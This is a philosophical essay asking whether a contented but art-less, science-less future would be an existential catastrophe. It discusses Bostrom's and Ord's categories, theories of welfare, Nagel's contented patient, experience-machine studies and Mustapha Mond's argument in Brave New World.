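# Dystopias without suffering: whether a contented future without art, science and learning would be an existential catastrophe

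## What makes a loss an existential catastrophe

A dystopia without suffering is an imagined future in which people are content but have lost things that seem to matter a great deal. In the version considered here, humanity survives and everyone is healthy and comfortable, but nobody makes or enjoys art, does science, or studies anything in order to understand it. No memory or record of these activities remains, so nobody misses them, and they can never be recovered. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Since humanity survives in this case, the question is whether losing art, science and learning would destroy most of that value.

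People without science could not deflect an asteroid or leave the Earth before the brightening sun makes it uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that a civilisation whose technology never matures might not outlast that date. If losing science were bad only because it led to early extinction, there would be little to discuss, so suppose that the loss leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. The question is then about final value, the value something has for its own sake, as opposed to instrumental value, which it has because of what it leads to. Anaesthesia has instrumental value because it prevents pain. Whether it is also worth having people who understand how it works, if machines would deliver it anyway, is a question about final value.

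### Bostrom's classes and Ord's dystopias

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe occurs if such a threat comes true. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It notes that a superintelligent AI system might create a nearly worthless future and still conserve *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas.

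Bostrom's scheme has four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, his term for close to the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently.

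By "dismally" Bostrom means that only a small part of the attainable value is realised, and by "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly put this right afterwards. Neither definition mentions pain or requires anyone to notice the loss. His examples of flawed realisation include a rich future whose machines have no consciousness, and one whose minds are far less happy than they could have been. He also mentions a future with "vast numbers of very happy minds" in which "some other crucial ingredient" of the best possible future is missing. He does not name the ingredient, but art, science and learning are obvious candidates, and a future missing all three would roughly match the contented future considered here.

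He uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Contented people who have merely stopped doing science still qualify. If they had lost the capacity for it, say through generations of genetic alteration, they would seem not to qualify, and their future would count as premature extinction even if billions of them were alive and contented.

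In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". He divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the inhabitants want them, as the EA Forum's entry on the subject explains. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. In the entry's example, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules, so the system survives although every citizen hates it. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. A desired dystopia is one that most people want. The best-known story of that kind is Aldous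 Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers have traded art and science for contentment.

The contented future belongs with the desired dystopias, though its people want it only in the sense that they have no wish to change it and have never had anything to compare it with. It is less clear whether it is a dystopia at all, because definitions differ. The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as a civilisation devoid of most value, while Ord writes of little or no value. A future that kept a third of the attainable value would meet the forum's definition but arguably not Ord's.

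### Science, art and the severity of an unnoticed loss

How Bostrom's scheme classifies a loss depends heavily on which activity disappears and when. If science ends before technological maturity and never resumes, the result is permanent stagnation, assuming that no machine carries on the research, since Bostrom's "humanity" would include such a machine. This classification requires no value judgement, because Bostrom defines human extinction and permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria. One form of stagnation is what he calls plateauing, in which progress levels off far below maturity. He imagines a stable global regime that blocks technological change and stays in power through surveillance and neurochemical manipulation.

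But calling stagnation an existential catastrophe does not settle whether understanding is valuable in itself. Bostrom regards stagnation as an enormous loss, at least on its face, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. This reason concerns the instrumental value of science, and it would stand even if understanding had no final value. Testing for final value requires comparing two futures with equally many people, equally happy and equally long-lived, only one of which contains science.

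Critics find it perverse to call stagnation an existential catastrophe. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists, who give the far future great weight in present decisions, would have to judge a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years to be a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war, merely because its technology stood still. Readers of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a paper on definitions by Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, disagreed about this too. One commenter doubted that losing a small chance of a vast future should be called a catastrophe. Another replied that getting stuck without further progress is normally meant to count as one, even if billions of people go on to lead good lives.

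The critic is right that a paradise below technological maturity is classified as permanent stagnation, however pleasant it is. Bostrom's answer is that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. He thinks most of them would be bad, but one could be beneficial, for instance if it pre-empted a worse one that was otherwise certain. So calling the paradise an existential catastrophe does not by itself condemn it. This answer is only partial because he also describes the classes other than extinction as comparable to extinction in seriousness. That claim about value depends on counting it as a loss when the lives that mature technology would have made possible never come about. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the classification without regretting the outcome.

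A civilisation could, by contrast, forget music and painting entirely and still develop its technology to the limit. It would then have reached maturity, so the loss could count only as flawed realisation or, if art disappeared later, as subsequent ruination. Bostrom defines both in terms of value, so the loss of art alone is an existential catastrophe only if most of the attainable value is lost with it. We can't determine that from the civilisation's capabilities alone.

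The contented future fits awkwardly into a second part of Bostrom's framework, a grid that classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person to all or almost all future generations, which he calls pan-generational. Severity is how badly an event affects the population at risk. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable one is significant but does not completely ruin people's quality of life, and a crushing one causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing.

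An unnoticed loss is the disappearance of something valuable that nobody then alive feels, remembers or can recognise as a loss. The scale's wording puts such a loss at the bottom, or below it. Yet if most of the future's value disappears with it, the definition of existential catastrophe puts it at the top. This conflict arises because the scale combines how noticeable a harm is with how much value it destroys. The two go together in plagues and wars, so the scale works well enough for them. Letting "quality of life" cover more than how life feels could repair the scale. Bostrom presumably needs some such reading, since he describes flawed realisation as pan-generational crushing and counts the case of the very happy minds as flawed realisation.

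The definition does not require anyone to detect the catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) describes Secret lock-in, a case in which a totalitarian government takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent. Only the government's inner core knows the rule is permanent, and everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a recovery that will never come. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that discovering the truth would merely inform people of it. Her subjects know that their lives are grim and are wrong only about how long this will last, whereas the contented people have no suffering to alert them. Still, if a catastrophe can be complete while its victims misjudge their prospects, the contented people's ignorance of what they have lost is not by itself a reason to deny that one has occurred.

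### Welfare and impersonal value

Whether the contented people have a reduced quality of life depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call welfare. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguished three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty.

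Theories of wellbeing mostly agree in ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, attribute this to present circumstances, in which money, health and education tend to promote happiness, the satisfaction of desires and the objective goods together. An advanced civilisation able to design its own inhabitants could produce one of these without the others, as in a future full of "happiness machines" that are blissful but lack meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future might lose almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of striving and understanding could instead be a tremendous waste, because the same resources would have supported more bliss.

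For a hedonist, then, contented people who are as happy as they would have been with art and science have lost nothing. (A hedonist can still condemn their future on other grounds. The EA Forum entry observes that on classical utilitarianism even a world where everyone lived like the most privileged people of today's richest nations might count as a dystopia, since it would fall so far short of a world optimised for positive experience.)

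Desire theories are harder to apply. The contented people seem to get what they want. Parfit considers a version called the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about their own life, including desires about things they cannot detect by introspection. Someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off for being deceived, even if they never find out. But the deception is bad for them because it frustrates a desire they have, and the contented people have no desire for art or science to frustrate.

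Parfit also argues that desire theories must count the preferences a person would have had in the alternatives. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He would regret neither choice, but he would be only mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play. The evening with the play is therefore better for him, even if he goes to the party and never regrets it. By the same reasoning, the contented people are worse off if they would have been much gladder of a life with art and science. This conclusion depends on a guess about how strongly they would have preferred a life they never had.

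On an objective-list theory, the contented future is clearly a loss because it lacks things on the list. Hedonists usually reply by asking whether knowledge would be any good to someone who took no pleasure in it and had no desire for it to continue. Many people answer no, and hedonists conclude that only the pleasure was good. Parfit objects that this assumes the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts. He sketches, without endorsing, a composite view on which the good life consists in having knowledge, rational activity, love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. On this view, having these things without wanting them, or enjoying life without having them, might have little or no value. The contented people have at most part of this good life. They may keep love, but they lack several of the other things their enjoyment should be directed at,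 so their lives could be worse on the composite view than on a plain list that counted pleasure as one good among others.

The loss may also be bad without making anyone worse off. Greaves notes that even trivial actions affect which people are later born, and the end of all art and science would be a much larger change. Most of the contented people would never have existed in a future that kept art and science, so it is hard to say that the loss makes them worse off. If the loss is still bad, part of the explanation may be impersonal value, which makes the world better without having to be good for any particular person. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe can accommodate such value. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of value unrelated to welfare could in principle be an existential catastrophe, and the forum post *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's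 remark that his focus on humanity is not supposed to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals.

Bostrom gives an example of how to reason when unsure whether such value exists. Suppose that an event would reduce biodiversity without affecting humans or any other being that matters morally. Someone who is unsure whether biodiversity has final value, but sure that the event would not be good, has reason to prefer that it not happen, because it might be bad. The same reasoning extends to art, with two limits. It gives only a reason of unknown strength to avoid the loss, which is not enough to show that the loss would be a catastrophe. It also fails for anyone who suspects that contentment requires giving up art, because that person thinks the loss might bring some good.

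### Four questions about the contented future

The contented future therefore raises four questions: whether the loss is bad for anyone, whether it can be bad even if it is bad for no one, how large it is, and whether it is permanent. Size and permanence need further definition.

Greaves measures size against extinction. Write *E* for the expected value of the future before the event, *E*(C) for its expected value given the event, and *E*(X) for its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. On the definition she favours, the event is an existential catastrophe if

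*E* − *E*(C) > α × (*E* − *E*(X)),

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% but would accept 50%. Put extinction at 0 and the expected value of the future at 100. A contented future worth 30 is then a catastrophe on the lower threshold and falls short of one on the higher.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a way to estimate such numbers. A near-best future is more than twice as good as the contented one if a coin toss between the near-best future and near-term extinction would be better than the certainty of the contented future. Many people would refuse that toss, which suggests that they think the contented future is more than half as good as the near-best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such intuitions tend to overrate pleasant futures, partly because value may behave like a product of several factors, so that a score near zero on one brings the total close to zero. If art and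 understanding multiply the value of happiness, a happy world without them may have almost no value, whereas if they only add to it, that world keeps whatever value happiness contributes. Greaves also uses a different baseline. She compares the event with what one could have expected, while Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with nearly the best that is feasible, so a contented future could be far below the best but only a little below expectation.

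A loss too small to be an existential catastrophe can still outweigh a risk of one. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. This would be a bad trade, even though it would prevent a possible existential catastrophe and cause none. Similarly, if losing art lowered the future's value by only 5%, the loss would not be an existential catastrophe, but it could still outweigh a small risk of one.

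A loss need not be strictly irreversible to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers a global dictatorship with around a 1% chance of being overthrown, and she still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe because it shifts so much probability from good futures to bad ones. The contented future may have a better chance of recovery than that. Its people have no motive to recover what they do not know they lost, but if they keep the capacity for curiosity, one of them might take up art, science or learning again by accident. Bostrom observes that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely it is that something will end it.

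## Nagel's contented patient: being deprived without noticing

Whether the contented future is bad for the people in it depends partly on whether anyone can be worse off without feeling it. Philosophers have mostly debated this using single lives. Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets his few remaining desires, so he is free from care. Nagel thinks most people would call this a severe misfortune, mainly for the man himself rather than for his family or society. Nagel does not think infants are unfortunate; people pity the adult who was reduced to this condition.

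### The patient and the betrayed man

Nagel's main subject is death, which he thinks can be bad only because of the goods it takes away. One objection is that nothing can be bad for someone who does not find it unpleasant, or at least mind it. The patient is a good test because he is still alive to be observed and plainly does not mind his condition. In Nagel's forceful version of the objection, the man is back in the condition he was in at three months old, apart from his size. Nobody pitied him then, and the adult who might have objected to his present condition is gone.

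Nagel replies that the objection is based only on the man's state at one moment. Some pleasures and pains do consist in such a state, but recognizing that a person has deteriorated requires knowing his history. Nagel therefore proposes that most good and bad fortune belongs to a person with a past and with possibilities. The patient's misfortune is easy to understand when we compare him with the man he was and the man he could be now. Nagel also mentions a man who cheerfully wastes his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants. This man has no injury, but his cheerfulness seems just as irrelevant to whether he is unfortunate.

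Nagel uses undiscovered betrayal to challenge the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the saying were true, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back would suffer no misfortune so long as they stayed polite to his face. Defenders of the saying usually answer that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. In a later version of the essay, Nagel replies that this is backwards: discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad for them.

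A hedonist might say that people can know they were betrayed and still be wrong about why it matters. People who discover a betrayal are upset because they believe it is bad for them, and that belief would upset them just as much if it were false. Intuitions here also depend on how one asks the question. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, remarks that people without philosophical training confidently say whether an event they never experience could make their lives worse, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs. This is his impression from conversation, not a survey result.

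The two cases count against different claims. The experience requirement is the claim that nothing can make a life better or worse for someone unless it affects that person's experience. If undiscovered betrayal is bad for the man, it is a counterexample to this requirement, because his experience stays exactly as it was. The brain injury changes the patient's experience enormously, even though he doesn't experience the change as bad, so it is not a counterexample. Someone could accept the experience requirement and still think the injury terrible, provided that some experiences are better than others in ways the person having them need not notice.

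Like the injury, losing art, science and learning changes what people experience. Nobody in the contented future hears a string quartet or works through a proof, even if their experience is just as pleasant as ours. The experience requirement therefore does not show that they have lost nothing. Showing that would require the narrower hedonist claim that only the pleasantness of an experience matters.

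### The life he would otherwise have had

Nagel's reasoning fits the comparative account of harm, on which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rough version, which it says is open to objections, an event harms me if it ensures that I will lack some good that I would otherwise have had. A person can be harmed in this way without feeling it, because the harm depends on a comparison with a life they never live.

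But whether the injury harmed the patient on this account depends on what makes one life better than another, which the account leaves open. Suppose that without the injury he would have lived another thirty years with 6 units of pleasure a year, and that thinking, reading and friendship would have added 4 units of value a year beyond the pleasure they gave. After the injury he lives the same thirty years with 7 units of pleasure a year and none of those other goods. The injury then harms him if the other goods count, because the value of the rest of his life falls from 300 units to 210, but benefits him if only pleasure counts, because the value rises from 180 to 210.

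A hedonist who dislikes this result can adopt Preference-Hedonism, a theory Parfit describes that ranks experiences by which ones the person prefers. Parfit's example is Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this theory, Freud was better off without the drugs. If the patient had a similar preference before his injury, a Preference-Hedonist can say that the injury harmed him, although he is now perfectly happy. This reply is weaker for the people in the contented future, who have had no occasion to form such a preference.

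### The Epicurean reply

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that all good and evil lie in sensation, so death, which ends sensation, is nothing to us. By the same reasoning, nothing bad has happened to the patient, because he feels nothing bad. Unlike Epicureans, hedonists can compare his life with the one he would otherwise have lived, though they count only pleasure and pain. They can therefore consider a loss of future pleasure bad even if nobody feels the loss. If the injury had left the patient with 5 units of pleasure a year instead of 7, they could agree with Nagel that it harmed him.

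An Epicurean can also ask who is worse off, and when. Before the injury the adult has lost nothing, and afterwards he may no longer exist, as Nagel himself acknowledges. Nagel answers that a misfortune need not have a definite time, even though the person it befalls must have lived at some time and place. So if the injury ended the man's existence, it was bad for him in the way that death is. This will not persuade anyone who denies that death is bad for the person who dies. But that denial implies that a painless and unexpected killing does the victim no harm, which is hard to accept. A consistent Epicurean would also have to say that sudden, painless human extinction harms none of its victims, so the objection gives little reason to be reassured about the contented future in particular.

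### The experience machine

The best-known test of the experience requirement is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about a machine that can give you any experience you want. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. In his 1989 version, you would not remember having entered, so knowing that your achievements were unreal could not spoil them.

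If only experience matters, a well-programmed experience machine should offer at least as good a life as reality does, but most people say they would refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the resulting argument as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. A better explanation of why they refuse would therefore undermine the argument.

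One possible explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested it by reversing Nozick's question. His participants imagined being told that, because of a mix-up, they had spent their whole lives in a machine. They could go back to their real lives, or stay connected and have their memory of being told erased. The description of real life varied, and 24 students read each version. Of those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, compared with half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

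The prison result shows little, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is more telling, because half of the students turned down a real and luxurious life. In another version, De Brigard told students only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% stayed. According to Weijers, Basil Smith got a fairly similar result, 71%, from a broader group in two countries. Smith also criticised the design because leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, so staying could be a rational way to keep your relationships. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that making the machine the status quo turns the bias in the machine's favour rather than removing it.

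When Weijers gave Nozick's original experience machine scenario to 79 students, 66 (84%) chose reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that the scenario ruled out, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. To try to reduce the effect of status quo bias, he then wrote a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and has had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences there. When asked what would be best for Boris, about 55% of respondents chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

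In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a 2018 talk, Weijers attributed 16 of these roughly 40 percentage points to reducing irrelevant features of the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality. Status quo bias is therefore only part of what is wrong with the original scenario. But the bias does occur elsewhere, and *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication of the first experiments on the subject, found strong support for it in three of four decision problems.

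Nozick's argument against hedonism can no longer rest on the 84%, because much of that majority disappears when the story changes in ways that should not matter. But the Boris result does not support hedonism either. A hedonist should think the machine is clearly better for Boris, since it is so much more enjoyable, yet nearly half of the students chose reality for him. Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence either way.

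Rowland argues that the Boris scenario cannot test hedonism properly, because someone may value reality and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. He therefore made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 participants, 73 said that Boris should choose reality, and seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection and asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If participants had thought the lives equally good, they should also have split roughly evenly between the two answers.

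I find that defence fairly convincing, but it doesn't resolve what Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call the freebie problem. If two lives are identical except that one includes an extra good, people can choose that life without giving anything up, so they may choose it even if they think the extra good is worth little. Even someone who was 95% sure that hedonism was true would have a reason to choose reality for Boris. Rowland's result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it is almost no evidence of how much, which is what matters for the contented future.

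The more recent surveys also suggest that people who refuse the machine are often protecting things the contented people would keep. Weijers offered a refined version of Nozick's machine to 140 American online workers, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and were out of reach, and 68% accepted. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with an experience pill, which changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world around them. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. The contented people have real friends and live in the real world, so they are closer to the pill-takers than to someone in the machine. None of these studies held pleasure, friendship and contact with reality fixed while varying only art, science and learning, as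 a survey about the contented people would have to do.

### From one patient to a whole society

Nagel's patient was once an intelligent adult, but most people in a lasting contented future would never have had what was lost, which matters a great deal for the comparative account.

Suppose that in 2100 a treatment removes everyone's interest in art, science and learning and leaves them content. Anna, a forty-year-old mathematician, would otherwise have gone on doing mathematics. If mathematics was good for her in a way that her new contentment doesn't make up for, the treatment harms her. She is a milder version of Nagel's patient. Her one-year-old son has never understood a proof, but he would have grown up to understand some, so Nagel's emphasis on a person's possibilities applies to him too.

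Now take Ben, born in 2290. Everyone grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceive a month later than they otherwise would have, they have a different child. The treatment changes how people spend their evenings, where they work and whom they meet, and so when and with whom they conceive. Almost certainly, nobody alive in 2300 would have existed in the other history. Other people would have existed instead of Ben, including, say, Clara, who plays the cello and studies geology.

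On the comparative account, the treatment makes Ben worse off only if his life is worse than the one he would otherwise have had, but he would not otherwise have had a life. If his life is worth living, it is hard to see what complaint he could have. Clara can't complain either, because she never exists. Nagel says much the same about Beethoven, whose childlessness may have been a sad thing for the world but was not a misfortune for the children he never had. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A different history produces different people, so none of them is worse off than they would have been.

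Suppose ten billion people are alive in 2300 in either history, with an average welfare of 60 in Ben's and 90 in Clara's. Total welfare is then 300 billion units lower in Ben's, but the treatment has made nobody alive at that time worse off. If the contented future lasts a million years with a steady population, people like Anna and her son, who were alive when the treatment came, make up roughly one in ten thousand of the people who live in it. Comparative harm to them could be very serious, but it is far too small to account for most of the value of the future.

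Earlier people may also be victims. Parfit imagines an exile who tried to bring up his children well and never learns that his mistakes made their lives go badly. On the Success Theory, this makes his life worse because he strongly wanted to be a good parent. Parfit argues that it should make no difference if the children's troubles begin only after his death. A composer who died in 2090, and who wanted above all to found a lasting tradition, might be worse off in the same way when nobody plays or remembers her music. She existed in both histories, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise for her. But people like her are also limited in number, and under the theory, only those who had such wishes about their own lives count.

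### Lacking what one never had

Ben might still have a complaint about something that happened after his conception. Suppose that the treatment affected only people alive in 2100, and that Ben has an ordinary human brain. If someone had taught him geometry when he was ten, he would have been the same person with a richer life. The non-identity problem rules out comparing Ben's life with a world in which the treatment never happened, but it doesn't rule out comparing it with the life he would have had if he had been taught. Unlike the treatment, the lack of teaching could harm every generation.

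However, nobody in 2300 knows any geometry to teach Ben. Nagel admits that some possibilities must be too remote for missing out on them to be a misfortune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Superman's powers. They would let me leap over tall buildings, but it would be silly to say that lacking them harms me. Ben's case lies somewhere between mine and that of a child whose parents keep him out of the local school. If a curious neighbour could have worked out some geometry from scratch and shown it to him, learning it was not so remote a possibility. If the treatment also altered the human genome so that nobody could learn geometry even with good teaching, Ben's case is much closer to mine.

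Nagel says that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for human beings if it were their natural condition. By itself, this suggests that the contented people stop being unfortunate once their condition has become normal. But he then denies that a condition stops being a misfortune just because it is normal. In the later version of his essay, he asks whether the prospect of dying after six months of agony would be any less unpleasant if it were inevitable for everyone. He adds that if people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that as things are it may just be a more widespread one.

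Nagel treats people differently from moles because life has already acquainted us with the goods that death takes away, whereas a mole cannot appreciate sight. He does not think a deprivation stops being a misfortune just because everyone suffers it. But since Ben, unlike Anna, is not acquainted with mathematics, Nagel's reasoning only weakly supports the idea that Ben is unfortunate.

Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), takes up the related question of whether human beings who have had very limited mental capacities from birth are unfortunate. He judges misfortune by an individual's own capacities and potential rather than by what is normal for its species. If a treatment gave a chimpanzee the mind of a human child and the chimpanzee later lost it again, its mind would then be entirely normal for a chimpanzee, but it would still seem to have suffered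 a misfortune. On McMahan's view, a being that never had the potential for higher goods is not unfortunate to lack them, whatever species it belongs to.

So whether Ben is unfortunate depends on how the loss came about. If he has the potential to enjoy music and do science, and his society leaves it undeveloped, he may be unfortunate, though Nagel's worry about remote possibilities still applies. If the treatment changed human biology before he was conceived, neither he nor his descendants are unfortunate. Oddly, this implies that removing future generations' capacity for science, though a more thorough loss, would have fewer victims than burning their books.

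A person can have a less good life without being unfortunate, so this doesn't prove that the thorough version is harmless. Nobody pities a mole for lacking music, yet most people would think it a change for the worse if moles, even very contented ones, replaced humanity. Likewise, Ben's life could contain much less of value than Clara's even though nothing bad ever happened to him.

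## Brave New World: art and science given up for contentment

In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), one of the rulers explains why the state gave up art and science, whereas nobody has explained or defended the treatment that gave people like Ben their contented future. The novel is set about six hundred years after Huxley wrote it, in a World State that grows people in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from the clever Alphas at the top to the Epsilons, whose brains the state deliberately damages, at the bottom. Each caste learns to like the work it will do. People amuse themselves with sports, casual sex and the "feelies", films they can feel as well as watch. They take a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains.

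John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this society on a reservation in New Mexico, with little to read except Shakespeare. After he tries to throw away a hospital's soma supply, he and two discontented Alphas, Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson, have to appear before Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who rule the world. Mond defends the World State to all three in chapter 16, and to the Savage alone in chapter 17.

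### Mond's argument

Mond thinks that art has value. In chapter 16, which opentextbc.ca's *Brave New World* (2014) reprints with notes, the Savage insists that *Othello* is better than the feelies, and Mond agrees at once. He says that stability requires giving up high art, and he thinks stability is worth that loss.

Mond's argument starts from the Nine Years' War, after which people would accept almost any control in return for a quiet life. He asks what the point of truth or beauty is when anthrax bombs are going off all around you. He argues that a society stays quiet only if its members are content, so they must have what they want and not want anything they can't have.

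Mond thinks great art is incompatible with the World State's stability, because you can't make tragedies without social instability, just as you can't make cars without steel. In *Othello*, a man kills his wife out of jealousy. The World State has abolished marriage and discourages strong attachments, so its people could not understand the play. Helmholtz, a professional propaganda writer, wants to write something new like *Othello* that they could understand. Mond tells him he never will, because they could not understand anything really like *Othello*. For them to understand it, the state would have to bring back the passions it removed for the sake of stability.

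Science is dangerous for a different reason: any discovery might change how people live. Mond, a former physicist, compares the science that remains to a cookery book to which nobody may add recipes without the head cook's permission. The state leaves even useful inventions unused. It could cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours, but when it tried a four-hour day in Ireland, unrest followed and soma consumption rose sharply. It could also synthesise all its food, but it keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes up more of their time.

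The Savage asks why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha. Mond replies that the Controllers once settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to run their own affairs. Nobody wanted the menial jobs, and within six years there was a civil war. When 19,000 had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again.

In chapter 17 Mond explains why religion has gone too. He reads out a passage in which the philosopher Maine de Biran says that religious feeling makes up for the losses of old age. In the World State people stay young and prosperous until they die, so they have no losses to make up for. If art's only use were to console people, the same argument could apply to its instrumental value, but Mond thinks *Othello* is better than the feelies even though nobody in his world needs consoling.

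Mond's argument is weakest where it moves from tragedy to art in general. He gives no reason why a stable society could not have string quartets, landscape paintings or comedies. A proof about prime numbers would also be unlikely to cause unrest, though Mond could reply that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be subversive. His fictional experiments would be poor evidence even if they were real. The Irish workers came from a society that had trained them to have no use for leisure, and the Alphas on Cyprus had learned to expect the best jobs, so neither experiment shows how people with a different upbringing would behave.

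Huxley later doubted that the choice was so stark. In a 1946 foreword, he says the novel's most serious defect is giving the Savage only two options, an insane life in the World State or a primitive and scarcely less abnormal one on the reservation. If he were rewriting the book, he would add a community of exiles who cooperate freely, have a decentralised economy and use science to serve people instead of adapting people to it. Their philosophy would be a "Higher Utilitarianism" that puts happiness second to humanity's "Final End", meaning knowledge of a transcendent God or ultimate reality.

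This third option is more a hope than a refutation. Mond could reply that a small community of like-minded exiles is much easier to keep peaceful than a world of two billion people. It also wouldn't justify art for its own sake, since Huxley makes everything in it serve a religious goal. But it makes the World State look worse, because if people could be sane and reasonably content while keeping art and science, Mond gave up a great deal that he didn't need to.

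### What a purer example would leave out

The World State differs from the contented future in ways that affect how readers judge it. Some art and science survive, and some people notice what has been lost. The state sends people who think for themselves to islands, where they can continue doing real science. Mond keeps a safe full of forbidden books and admits that he sometimes regrets giving up physics. If the Controllers lost power, the islanders could start reviving science at once and recover Shakespeare from Mond's collection. The World State is a desired dystopia for most of its inhabitants, but its loss of art and science is not yet permanent.

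*Brave New World* also contains a good deal of suffering. The state uses electric shocks and loud noises to make lower-caste infants dislike books. Bernard is miserable for much of the story, the Savage's mother dies in terror after months of heavy soma use, and the Savage eventually tortures and kills himself. A reader horrified by the novel may be reacting to any of this.

Besides art and science, the World State has given up families and lasting love, and it deliberately stunts most people's intelligence. Someone could think these other losses terrible and still not mind much about the loss of art.

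A purer version of Huxley's world would have no islands, shocks, castes or Controllers. Its people would be as intelligent as we are, fall in love and bring up their own children. They would spend their evenings eating, talking and playing cards, and it would never occur to them to write a play or wonder what the stars are. Many readers would probably find this world dull rather than horrifying. That reaction is a better guide to what they think of losing art and science in itself, though it may still be too mild, because it is easy to overlook what is missing when the people described are happy.

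### What the inhabitants' satisfaction proves

Mond's best evidence is that nearly everyone likes the World State. But a state can make sure that people have what they want either by giving them more or by getting them to want less. People are equally satisfied either way, so their satisfaction cannot show which the World State has done.

Philosophers discuss this as adaptive preferences, which are shaped by the options a person has had, so that the person no longer wants what is unavailable. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thinks this happens unconsciously, as a way of escaping the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If someone fenced off the grapes and defended the fence by pointing out that the fox doesn't like grapes anyway,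 the defence would be circular, since the fox dislikes them only because he can't have them.

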